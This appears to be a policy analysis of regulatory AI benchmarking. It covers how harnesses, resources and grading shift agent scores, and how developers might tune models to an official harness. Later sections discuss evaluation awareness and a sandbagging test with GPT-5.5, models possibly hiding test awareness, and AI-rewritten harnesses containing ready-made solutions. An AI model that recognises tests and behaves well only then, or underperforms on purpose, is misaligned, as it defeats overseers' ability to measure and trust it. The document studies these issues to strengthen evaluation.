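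**Declared assumptions.** OpenAI could report only the 70.3 percent score and argue that GPT is below the threshold. It would have to convince the reviewers that the standard harness had brought out the model's full ability, which would be very hard given how much compaction and retained reasoning help its other models. The rule would therefore stop a misleading claim of safety. But the two companies could submit scores from entirely different setups, so the regulator might not learn which model is better.

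| Regulator's question | Two scores | Panel | Declared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model does better under the same conditions? | Answered for one harness | Answered for several | Not answered |
| What is the most each model can do? | Answered as well as the second setup allows | A lower bound | Depends on the tester's effort |
| Does a low score show that a model is safe? | Only if the second setup was strong | Only if the panel included a strong harness | Experts must decide |

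None of the three would show whether a model's safeguards hold, unless one of the setups were designed to attack them.

### Cost and conflicting numbers

Extra runs can be expensive. At retail prices, ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings cost about $240,000 in the standard harness and another $118,000 in the adapted one. Each of the 12 runs cost more than $17,000, above the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. A panel multiplies the work, and running every combination in Harness-Bench once takes 19,180 task attempts.

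Other tests are much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on their whole experiment, about 12 cents per attempt. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks would cost $3,550 in one harness and $14,200 in four. A leading developer could still easily pay the larger amount. Cost is a stronger objection for small developers and outside testers, who also need staff to get several harnesses working before a release. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring the extra runs only for the most capable models or those near a threshold.

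Supporters of a single harness object that allowing a second score would again let developers search for a setup that flatters their model. This matters in a ranking, but much less in a test for dangerous abilities, where a high score shows that the model has the ability. They also worry that when the two scores conflict, a company will cite whichever one helps it. Lawmakers would need to specify which score counts for which decision. For instance, regulators could rank models by the official score and set safeguards according to the highest credible one.

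Opponents of a fixed harness object to giving official status to a score they consider wrong. After its poor ARC-AGI-3 result, OpenAI recommended comparing models on tests with retained reasoning and compaction, so it would probably object to a baseline without them even if a better score were published beside it. A baseline may also be less neutral than it looks. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface without features that Claude's interface already had.

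Both sides have reason to worry that readers will remember only one score. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on launch day, but people spread a comparison of Astra's score in the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's in the standard one. The Next Web, which pointed out the mismatch, had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

In that case the higher number displaced the baseline. The opposite could happen under a law with a threshold, because companies and officials would focus on whichever score had legal consequences. If that were the official score, developers would have little reason to put effort into the second test, and a dangerous ability that appeared only there might get no response. A regulator could reduce this risk by attaching consequences to the second score too, such as an automatic review whenever it crosses the threshold and the official score does not.

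## How much of a score comes from the harness

All the proposals above assume that the choice of harness changes scores enough to matter, but researchers have measured effects of very different sizes. In one comparison, switching harnesses changed a model's score by nearly 48 percentage points. In another, with 53,100 runs, the average scores of five harnesses were within 2.4 points of each other. Both results are probably right, because the comparisons used different models, harnesses and tasks.

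### The four parts of a score

A score can be high because the model is good, because the harness helps every model, because the two suit each other, or because of luck. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses three times each on their medical tasks, and wrote each score as a sum:

*y*ₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect αₘ is how far model *m*'s average across the harnesses lies above or below μ, and the harness effect βₕ is how far harness *h*'s average across the models does. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of the average for model *m* on harness *h* after subtracting the first three terms, and εₘₕᵣ is the random variation in run *r*.

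When a tester compares models A and B in the same harness, μ and βₕ cancel. Apart from luck, this leaves

gap = [α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A,*h*) − γ(B,*h*)]

A harness that adds 20 points to every model does not change their ranking, because the harness effect, βₕ, cancels when two models are compared. The order changes only if the interaction between model and harness favours the weaker model by more than the difference between the two models' averages. βₕ does not cancel when scores are compared with a fixed threshold, so the same harness could raise every model above it.

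To compare the sizes of the four parts, researchers square each one, add up the squares over all runs, and express each sum as a share of the total. Averaged over four kinds of medical task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variation, the harness for 12, the interaction for 12 and luck for 18. The shares varied by task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40 percent. In clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, luck accounted for 40 percent and the model for only 36 percent.

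These shares depend on which models and harnesses a study tests. Adding a very weak model would raise the share attributed to the model, even if the harnesses stayed the same.

### Gaps of 10 points or more

The largest well-known score gaps between harnesses come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic project that runs models in more than one harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, including a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of those 50 tasks in SWE-agent, a harness built for software repair, and 34 percent in HAL's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 percentage points.

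Gaps of that size are too large to be due to luck, because with 50 tasks the difference between two scores like Claude's has a standard error of about 9 points. But the comparison is between a specialised harness and a general one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. A regulator would be unlikely to choose the general harness for a test of software repair.

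Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed scores on the full SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the harness the biggest single influence on scores in that test and says it matters most for weaker models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and sixth-best models in the standard harness.

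Zhang and colleagues found an even more lopsided result in an experiment with three models and three harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models. Splitting their published scores into the parts described above gives 88 percent for the harness, 3 percent for the model and 9 percent for the interaction, which here includes luck. Most of the harness's effect was therefore an improvement shared by all three models. The models' rankings still changed between harnesses because the interaction was about three times as large as the model effect.

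Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. Both choices make the harness look more important, and the researchers do not claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds elsewhere.

Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed the HAL data and also concluded that harnesses explained more of the variation than models did, after adjusting for the benchmark and the price of each run. The price adjustment probably contributes to this result. Better models tend to cost more, so adjusting for price removes part of the difference between models.

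### Gaps of a few points

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences. It tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. Each pair of model and harness attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The study left out one pair for technical reasons, leaving 59 pairs and 53,100 runs.

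The average score of the 11 models that ran in every harness ranged from 42.9 percent in Claude Code to 45.2 percent in OpenClaw. Averaged across harnesses, the individual models' scores ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 percent. The model accounted for 95.7 percent of the variation in scores, the harness for 0.4 percent, and the interaction between the two, including luck, for 4 percent. The lead author has a conflict of interest because he or she works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, but OpenClaw finished only a hundredth of a point ahead of Pi.

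Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, with eight models, 54 benchmarks and 6,627 tasks. They ran each model in a common harness, Terminus-2, and in its maker's own harness. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. The models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a large gap between models was almost certain.

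*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a smaller study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, scores differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18 points, so the study cannot rule out a substantial effect. The harnesses differed most clearly in token use, with one using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

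Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, a check that earlier comparisons lacked, to measure how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13 percent of the tasks, and rerunning the same harness altered just as many.

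On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average over four models, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only one tool. For individual models, Liu and Han could usually rule out a gap of more than 5 points between two harnesses. But OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not let the model continue after a reply reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

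### How the leaders change places

The small average effect in ShellBench hides a reversal at the top. These are the percentages of attempts that passed, with the leader in each harness in bold:

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.4 | 60.0 | **63.0** |
| Pi | **65.3** | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| Hermes | 64.7 | **65.3** | 64.7 |
| Codex | **64.7** | 60.0 | 63.6 |
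| Claude Code | 55.4 | **63.0** | 53.2 |
| Average | 62.5 | 61.9 | 61.4 |

Each of the three models comes first in at least one harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Claude Code and trails it by 4.3 points in Pi.

The formula for the gap shows that the reversal comes from the interaction between model and harness. Claude averages 62 percent over these two harnesses and GPT averages 60.35, a model effect of 1.65 points in Claude's favour. The two models together average 63.15 percent in Pi and 59.2 in Claude Code, but that difference cancels when a tester compares the models in the same harness. With no interaction, Claude would lead by 1.65 points in both harnesses.

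The average of all four scores is 61.175. Without an interaction, GPT would therefore score 60.35 + 63.15 − 61.175 = 62.325 in Pi. It scored 65.3, almost 3 points more, and Claude scored almost 3 points less than expected. The opposite happened in Claude Code. The interaction therefore moves the gap by 5.95 points each way:

- Claude Code: 1.65 + 5.95 = 7.6 points in Claude's favour
- Pi: 1.65 − 5.95 = −4.3, or 4.3 points in GPT's favour

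Random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain this. The standard deviation between attempts was typically 2 points, so the gap between two three-attempt averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A different set of 100 tasks could still produce larger or smaller gaps.

Koc and colleagues compared complete products, so they cannot tell which feature caused the reversal. One clue is that the three OpenAI models made 144 to 184 percent more tool calls in Claude Code than they did on average across the harnesses. The grading also affected the results. On the restaurant task, the models chose the right place in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the answer did not name the files it was based on. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues removed the requirements about sources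 and outdated information from all the tasks, Codex rose from fourth to first among the harnesses.

Other studies have found the same kind of interaction. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a test of multi-step research questions. In the study's regression, moving from the first harness to the third had an effect of +1.29 on the baseline model but −0.84 on Claude Haiku. The baseline model's gain almost disappeared in a second subset of the data, so the size of these effects also depends on the questions.

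Shi and colleagues tested nine models on Harbor-Index, a collection of 82 hard tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 28 percent in OpenAI's Codex and 19.5 percent in Terminus-2, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20.7 percent in Claude Code and 15.9 percent in Terminus-2. Several cheaper models, which have no harness of their own in the study, did slightly better in Terminus-2 than in Claude Code. A regulator that chose Terminus-2 as the official harness would therefore have narrowed the gap between the leaders and the rest. Each model attempted each task only once in each harness, so the 8.5-point difference between GPT-5.5's two scores amounts to seven tasks.

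### Ranking products and ranking models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) examines how well a ranking would hold up if someone repeated the test with different tasks and harnesses. It applies a method from psychological testing to the HAL data. The method defines reliability as the variation the tester wants to measure, divided by the sum of that variation and the error. Reliability ranges from 0, when the ranking reflects only error, to 1, when it contains no error.

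For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the formula is

*R* = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/*n*ₜ + σ²(MH)/*n*ₕ + σ²(e)/(*n*ₜ*n*ₕ)]

The symbols stand for:

- σ²(M): the lasting differences between models
- σ²(MT): how much the models' relative strength changes from task to task
- σ²(MH): the model-harness interaction
- σ²(e): the remaining variation, including luck
- *n*ₜ and *n*ₕ: the number of tasks and the number of harnesses

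The harness effect is missing because it cancels when all the models run in the same harnesses.

A buyer may instead want to rank complete products, such as Claude in Claude Code against GPT in Codex. The harness and its fit with the model are then part of the product, so the numerator includes both the harness effect and the interaction, which no longer counts as error. Across HAL's nine benchmarks, the reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking products and 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. A leaderboard that helps buyers choose a product can therefore be a poor guide to which company has the better model.

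Adding tasks does little to help. As *n*ₜ grows, the two terms divided by it shrink towards zero, but the interaction term stays:

*R* → σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MH)/*n*ₕ]

Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

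To illustrate the effect of using more harnesses, suppose that σ²(M) and σ²(MH) are both 1, σ²(MT) is 2 and σ²(e) is 3.3. The first three values are invented, and the last is close to the value the method assumes.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.77 |

Suppose a tester has 200 runs per model and has used 50 of them to run 50 tasks in one harness. Using the rest to run the same tasks in three more harnesses would help a great deal, while adding 150 new tasks in the first harness would help almost not at all. The new tasks would only measure more precisely how well each model does in that harness, including any advantage a model gets from being well suited to it.

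The real estimates are uncertain because HAL has only two or three harnesses per benchmark, usually a general one and a specialised one. The SWE-bench subset has 24 models but only 26 pairs of model and harness, so very few models ran in both harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also measured how well the rankings from two harnesses agree. For Online Mind2Web, they estimated agreement at 0.15, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. Reliability also falls when the models perform similarly, even if the test is well designed.

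### Memory, connections and internet access

Scores can change even when the model and the harness stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

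Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut failures of the test environment from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but it did not clearly change the success rate, because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 percentage points, while environment failures fell by only 1.6. Success rose because the model could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard tools, which used up the memory under a tight limit before they wrote any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, just as a harness can.

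The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that each benchmark specify both the resources a task is guaranteed and the higher limit at which the system stops it. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until testers do this.

The connection to the model can affect a score more than the memory does. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer service test between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. Internet access can also change scores. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts. Liu and Han threw out those runs and blocked the connection. Two testers using the same harness could get very different scores if only one blocked it.

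### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how close the models are in performance. The first two rows of the table below use the shares that Koc and colleagues report, and the other two apply the same method to published scores. The interaction share includes chance variation in the scores.

| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, 11 models | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
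| ShellBench, top five models | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| ShellBench, top three models | 2% | 55% | 43% |
| Zhang and colleagues' three coding models | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The first three rows come from the same experiment. With weak models included, the harness hardly seems to matter, but among the top three models it matters far more than the choice of model. The result also depends on which harnesses are compared. The two GPT models did badly in Claude Code, and excluding that harness raises the model's share among the top three from 2 to 37 percent.

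Task length matters because much of a harness's work begins only when a run gets long. The typical ShellBench run took between one and three minutes, depending on the harness, which leaves little history to manage. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching off their own harness's summaries of earlier steps. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then ran out of space in 67 of 72 attempts at long browser tasks, and its success rate fell by 39 points. The same change made almost no difference on short clinical calculations. The 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3, where the harness controlled how much history the model kept, fits this pattern.

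A task that takes a person a long time may still be short for a model. Liu and Han's hard tasks would take a software engineer at least an hour, yet no harness led consistently on them. Wang and colleagues found that commercial harnesses summarised the history in only 2 to 5 percent of runs at the models' normal context windows, so differences in how harnesses summarise could not have affected the scores of the other runs.

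Older comparisons tend to show larger gaps, partly because some early harnesses were poor. Current products have converged on similar tools, and Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought no significant improvement for a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. Better models may also cope with a poor harness more easily. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores had less variation in their scores across harnesses.

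ShellBench found the opposite, with stronger models varying more between harnesses. The gap between the best and worst harnesses was 9.9 points for the typical model in the top five, compared with 6.2 points for the typical model among all 11. This may be partly because a model that passes only 20 percent of the time has little room to fall. Grading probably matters too, since ShellBench gives no credit for partly correct work, while the averages in Harness-Bench include partial credit. When Harness-Bench counted only perfect results, even its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by 9.1 points between harnesses.

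Some large gaps in scores come from how well someone connected the harness to the test. Liu and Han describe a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, where it had trouble with the tools. A regulator would hopefully notice and fix faults like these before publishing a score, so these gaps are weak evidence of how two well-built harnesses would compare.

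Finally, people tend to publish and repeat the most striking gaps. Epoch AI's figures are "up to" 11 and 15 points, and the HAL gaps that Zhang and colleagues quote are among the largest on that leaderboard. If two runs of the same system disagree on 13 percent of tasks, as Liu and Han found, the difference between their scores on a 50-task test has a standard error of √(0.13 / 50), or 5.1 points. Across ten such comparisons, the largest gap would average about 10 points even though the system had not changed. Chance cannot explain a gap of 34 points, but it could explain many of the smaller ones.

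For current, well-connected products on fairly short tasks, the best estimate is that changing the harness usually moves a model's score by less than 5 points, though by 8 to 14 points in particular pairs. Much larger effects are plausible on long tasks that overflow the model's memory, but there is less evidence for these because long runs are expensive and few researchers have repeated them in several harnesses.

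### What this means for a ranking

Almost any competent harness would correctly rank two models that are far apart in performance. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 in all five ShellBench harnesses, by 9.8 to 19.9 points. If regulators required a single harness, those two would still be ranked correctly, and the extra cost of a panel would bring little benefit.

The top of the ranking, which attracts the most attention, depends on the harness. A regulator that required Pi would rank GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.2, while one that required Claude Code would report the opposite. SafetyRepro showed that changing the prompt can reverse a ranking on simple questions, and ShellBench shows that changing the commercial harness can do the same on practical work.

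The regulator could reduce the problem by choosing a harness that shifts every model's score by a similar amount. In ShellBench, the difference between a model's score in OpenClaw and its own average had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across models. In Claude Code, the standard deviation was 4.7 points. If two models' deviations are unrelated, the gap between their scores would typically be off by about 2 points in OpenClaw and almost 7 in Claude Code. Someone other than the OpenClaw Foundation should check this result before a regulator relies on it.

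Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would also raise the reliability of a model ranking, from 0.44 to 0.75, because a model that happens to suit one benchmark is unlikely to have the same advantage in all nine. Adding benchmarks does not remove an advantage that the official harness gives a model on all of them.

The regulator should also treat close scores as ties. According to Liu and Han, a test with 445 tasks detects a real difference of about 5 points four times out of five. With 45 tasks, a tester would miss a 12-point difference about half the time. A ministry that sees a 2-point lead on a small test would do better to choose on price. On ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol finished 1.1 points behind GPT-6 Astra and cost about a sixth as much per attempt.

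### What this means for a threshold

A threshold is more sensitive to the harness than a ranking is, because a harness that raises every model's score can change which models pass without changing their ranking. Suppose a law had applied to any model that solved at least 60 percent of Zhang and colleagues' coding problems. None of the three models would have reached the threshold in the minimal or improved harness, but all three would have in the full harness.

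ShellBench gives a similar result with commercial harnesses. At a threshold of 60 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 passes in all five harnesses, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol pass in four, and Gemini 4 Carbon passes in three. Two auditors who picked different harnesses at random would disagree about each GPT model 40 percent of the time, and about Gemini 60 percent of the time.

Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine HAL benchmarks. A legal threshold such as 60 percent therefore means little unless the law also specifies the harness, the budget and the computing resources. The regulator would have to set the threshold by running familiar models in that exact setup, and repeat the process whenever it updated the harness. If an update raised every score by 8 points and the threshold stayed the same, models could become subject to the law without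 becoming more dangerous.

The choice of harness may matter less for rules about a model's conduct than for rules about its abilities. Koc and colleagues recorded how often each model failed a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email. The model accounted for 75.5 percent of the variation in these failures and the harness for 4.7 percent. The harnesses with the highest and lowest failure rates were only 3 points apart. But many of the failures were incomplete answers, and the tasks were short, so a regulator could not assume that the harness would matter as little for an agent that works alone for hours.

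## Whether developers would tune models to the official harness

If a law attaches consequences to scores from one harness, every developer has a reason to prepare its models for that harness. Tuning to the test means changing a product so that it does better on a known test without improving as much outside it. This can happen in four ways, sometimes without the developer intending it.

| Route | What changes the score | Does the developer intend it? |
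|---|---|---|
| Training on the tasks | The model has already seen the questions, the answers or close variants | Sometimes, but training data can include them by accident |
| Training on the harness | The model has practised with the official tools and formats | Usually, often for ordinary product reasons |
| Choosing the version | The developer tests several versions and submits the one with the best score | Yes |
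| Recognising the test | The model behaves differently when it detects a test | Not necessarily |

A developer can train on leaked tasks or submit the best of several versions whichever harness the regulator uses. A fixed public harness mainly increases the other two risks, because every official test has the same tools, wording and layout.

### Training on the tasks

OpenAI calls a result contaminated if the tasks, answers or close variants were in the training data, or if an agent can find them during the test. Kapoor and Stroebl identified eight cases where agents found the answers to AssistantBench, a test of online research, in its published dataset or in a paper.

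Kapoor and Stroebl also found a leak in the official harness for τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service desk. The harness shows the model some worked examples, and the file of examples contained real test tasks. They had spent about $1,000 on runs before they noticed, and they threw out every result from that harness. The models' developers had done nothing wrong. If a regulator had required that harness, the regulator would have been giving test answers to the models.

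Deliberately training a model for a test can greatly raise its score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of one model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The version trained without leaderboard data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a related test. When leaderboard data made up 70 percent of the training mix, the model won 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

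The model in that experiment was trained on conversations like those in the test, so keeping the exact questions secret would not have prevented the gain. Testing also gives developers more of such training data, because the prompts pass through their servers. Cohere collected 5.9 percent of the leaderboard's prompts with one model entered and 19.4 percent with three.

New tasks can fail to expose tuning if they are built the same way as old ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined harnesses that an AI model had repeatedly rewritten to raise a score. On one well-known benchmark, 89 percent of the gain came from overfitting, meaning it depended on peculiarities of the benchmark. Some of the harnesses contained ready-made solutions, and the most extreme ones never called the model they were meant to help. They still did almost perfectly on types of task the researchers had held back,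 perhaps because the AI that wrote them already knew the benchmark.

On a mathematics test in the same study, a small model in a tuned harness correctly answered all 53 questions that contained a certain type of answer option, but only 22 of the other 71. Someone who saw only its overall score of 60 percent would have missed the difference.

A required harness would prevent this kind of tuning, because developers could not rewrite the harness. They could still teach a model the same shortcuts in training. Generating each task from a new random seed makes exact questions harder to memorise, but *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* warns that a model may still have learned the generator or its templates.

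### Training on the harness

After training a model on text, developers usually have it practise tasks in a harness and reward successful attempts. The model learns the harness's tool names, the format for requesting tools and the way errors appear. A company that sells a coding agent has good reason to train its model this way, whether or not anyone will test it.

Some of what the model learns may work only in that harness. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents trained in a crude harness with those trained in a more informative one. Both groups could do similarly well under familiar conditions, but those scores did not predict that the agents from the crude harness would do far worse when only the protocol for calling tools changed.

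The evidence for commercial models is more mixed. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) measures how well models can improve a harness, and ran them both in their maker's own software and in a shared harness. The shared harness gave the better result in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the maker's software in nine. But on GAIA's research questions, both GPT models did much better in OpenAI's Codex than in the shared harness, while the Claude and Kimi models did about equally well in their makers' software and the shared harness. The weak results of GPT models in Claude Code, described above, also suggest that those models fit poorly with a rival's product. Training could explain these differences, but so could the harnesses' features.

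If one harness became official, developers would probably train their models on it. This would be a problem for a ranking, because a model could gain several points without improving in the other software its customers use. It would be much less of a problem for a test of the most a model can do. A model that uses the harness's tools badly scores below its real ability, so some training with them makes the score more accurate.

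Where a low score is an advantage, a developer could leave the official harness's format out of its training. The model might then fail dangerous tasks in the official harness that it could complete in the developer's own. Bad intent would be hard to prove, because the developer could say that it trained the model for the software its customers use.

### Choosing which version to submit

Chatbot Arena let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Companies do have an ordinary reason to test several versions, because development often ends with a few good candidates to choose between.

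Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Each identical copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95 percent interval, the standard error is about 10.7 points. The formula for picking the best of several setups also applies to versions, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 2.0 × 10.7, or 21 points, above their average by luck alone. With a limit of three versions, the advantage would be about 0.85 × 10.7, or 9 points. Real differences between versions would add to both figures.

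If the official harness is public, developers can also run it on their own computers and choose which version to submit before the official test. Customers may not receive the version that was scored. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena could not guarantee that the two matched, so a regulator would have to record the exact version behind each score and check it against what the company later sold.

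### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked which were which. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

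This measures what models can do when asked directly, and they may not raise the question unprompted. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. On some software tasks, GPT-5.4 almost always described the purpose as practical when asked about the motivation for the exchange, but usually classified the same records as tests when asked where they came from.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that GPT-5.5 recognised when it was being tested. In one exercise, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50 percent. According to OpenAI, the model was led to believe that a high score might cause the company to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6 percent of the questions correctly. But 52 percent of the samples showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised a test, compared with none when it had no reason to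 underperform. OpenAI reports that in some samples the model explicitly called the exercise a test of deception or deliberate underperformance.

GPT-5.5 did not underperform, which is reassuring about its ability score. The result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave outside a test, because it may have had no tendency to underperform, or it may have recognized the test and avoided underperforming. Across Apollo's tests, 22.1 percent of samples showed spoken or written signs that the model was aware of being tested, up from 17.3 percent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 percent for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

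In another case, Ivanov, citing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, notes that Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model was aware of being tested.

A fall in these figures would also be ambiguous. Apollo, in comments on GPT-5.6 Sol quoted by Forkast, said that fewer visible signs of awareness could mean that a model is less aware or that it hides its awareness better. METR, which saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, says it might worry more if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade detection.

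A model could learn to recognise a public harness without its developer planning it, either from documentation and old logs in its training data or from being trained in the harness itself. A developer could also cheat by writing software that detects the official prompt and changes the model's settings. Some manufacturers have cheated in product tests in a similar way.

### Does the format give the test away?

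A fixed harness would put even fresh private tasks in a familiar setting. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) examined the clues that six small open models used to identify tests. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details accounted for over 90 percent of the reasons the models gave. In models with around 12 billion, the share fell to about 60 percent, and most of the other reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the request.

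Singh and Chaudhary then rewrote 200 prompts that the models had confidently identified as tests. Rewriting changed the models' answer to "real use" 48 percent of the time on average. Adding a second method, which suppresses signs of awareness inside the model, raised this to 70.5 percent. So format strongly affects whether a model recognizes a test, but disguising the format is not enough to hide one. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. A model's stated reasons also may not be its real ones. The trend suggests that larger models would rely less on format and more on the task's content.

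A harness that only regulators use would be the easiest for models to recognise, because its opening instructions would in effect label every session as a test. Tests run in a popular commercial harness would be harder to identify, because the same tools and instructions would appear in millions of ordinary sessions. Testers have already built a harness whose coding sessions several leading models could barely tell from real ones. But a commercial harness may give its maker's models an advantage, so the regulator would have to trade some fairness for realism.

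A public harness with private tasks is reasonably reliable for measuring ability if the tasks are varied and the developer has no strong reason to want a low score. It is much less reliable for measuring conduct, because a model that recognises the test can behave well until it ends.

### Defences

No single defence covers all four routes, and several create problems of their own.

| Defence | What it helps prevent | What it misses |
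|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Memorised answers | Shortcuts that work on any task of the same type |
| Rotating the tasks | Training on questions from earlier tests | The familiar format |
| Random variation of the harness | Gains that depend on one format | Clues in the tasks themselves |
| A limit on submissions | Picking a lucky or specially tuned version | Private rehearsals |
| Access without logging | The developer copying or watching the test | The model recognising the test |
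| A second, unannounced test | Special treatment of the official test | Some dangerous abilities, because safeguards block the tasks |

Private tasks are the easiest to justify, and OpenAI recommends private or newly written ones where possible. The regulator should vary how it constructs them as well as their details. It should also replace used tasks that the developer could have seen, which means paying experts to keep writing new ones.

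A regulator could vary the harness by changing the names and order of the tools, the wording of the instructions and the format of requests, without changing what the tools can do. It would use the same variations for every model. Suppose model A scores 70 percent in the published version and averages 58 percent across the variations, while model B scores 66 and 64 percent. A's large drop suggests that its lead came from familiarity with the published format. The tool-protocol experiment supports this approach, but an awkward variation could make a capable model look weak, so the regulator would need to try several variations and check that each one works.

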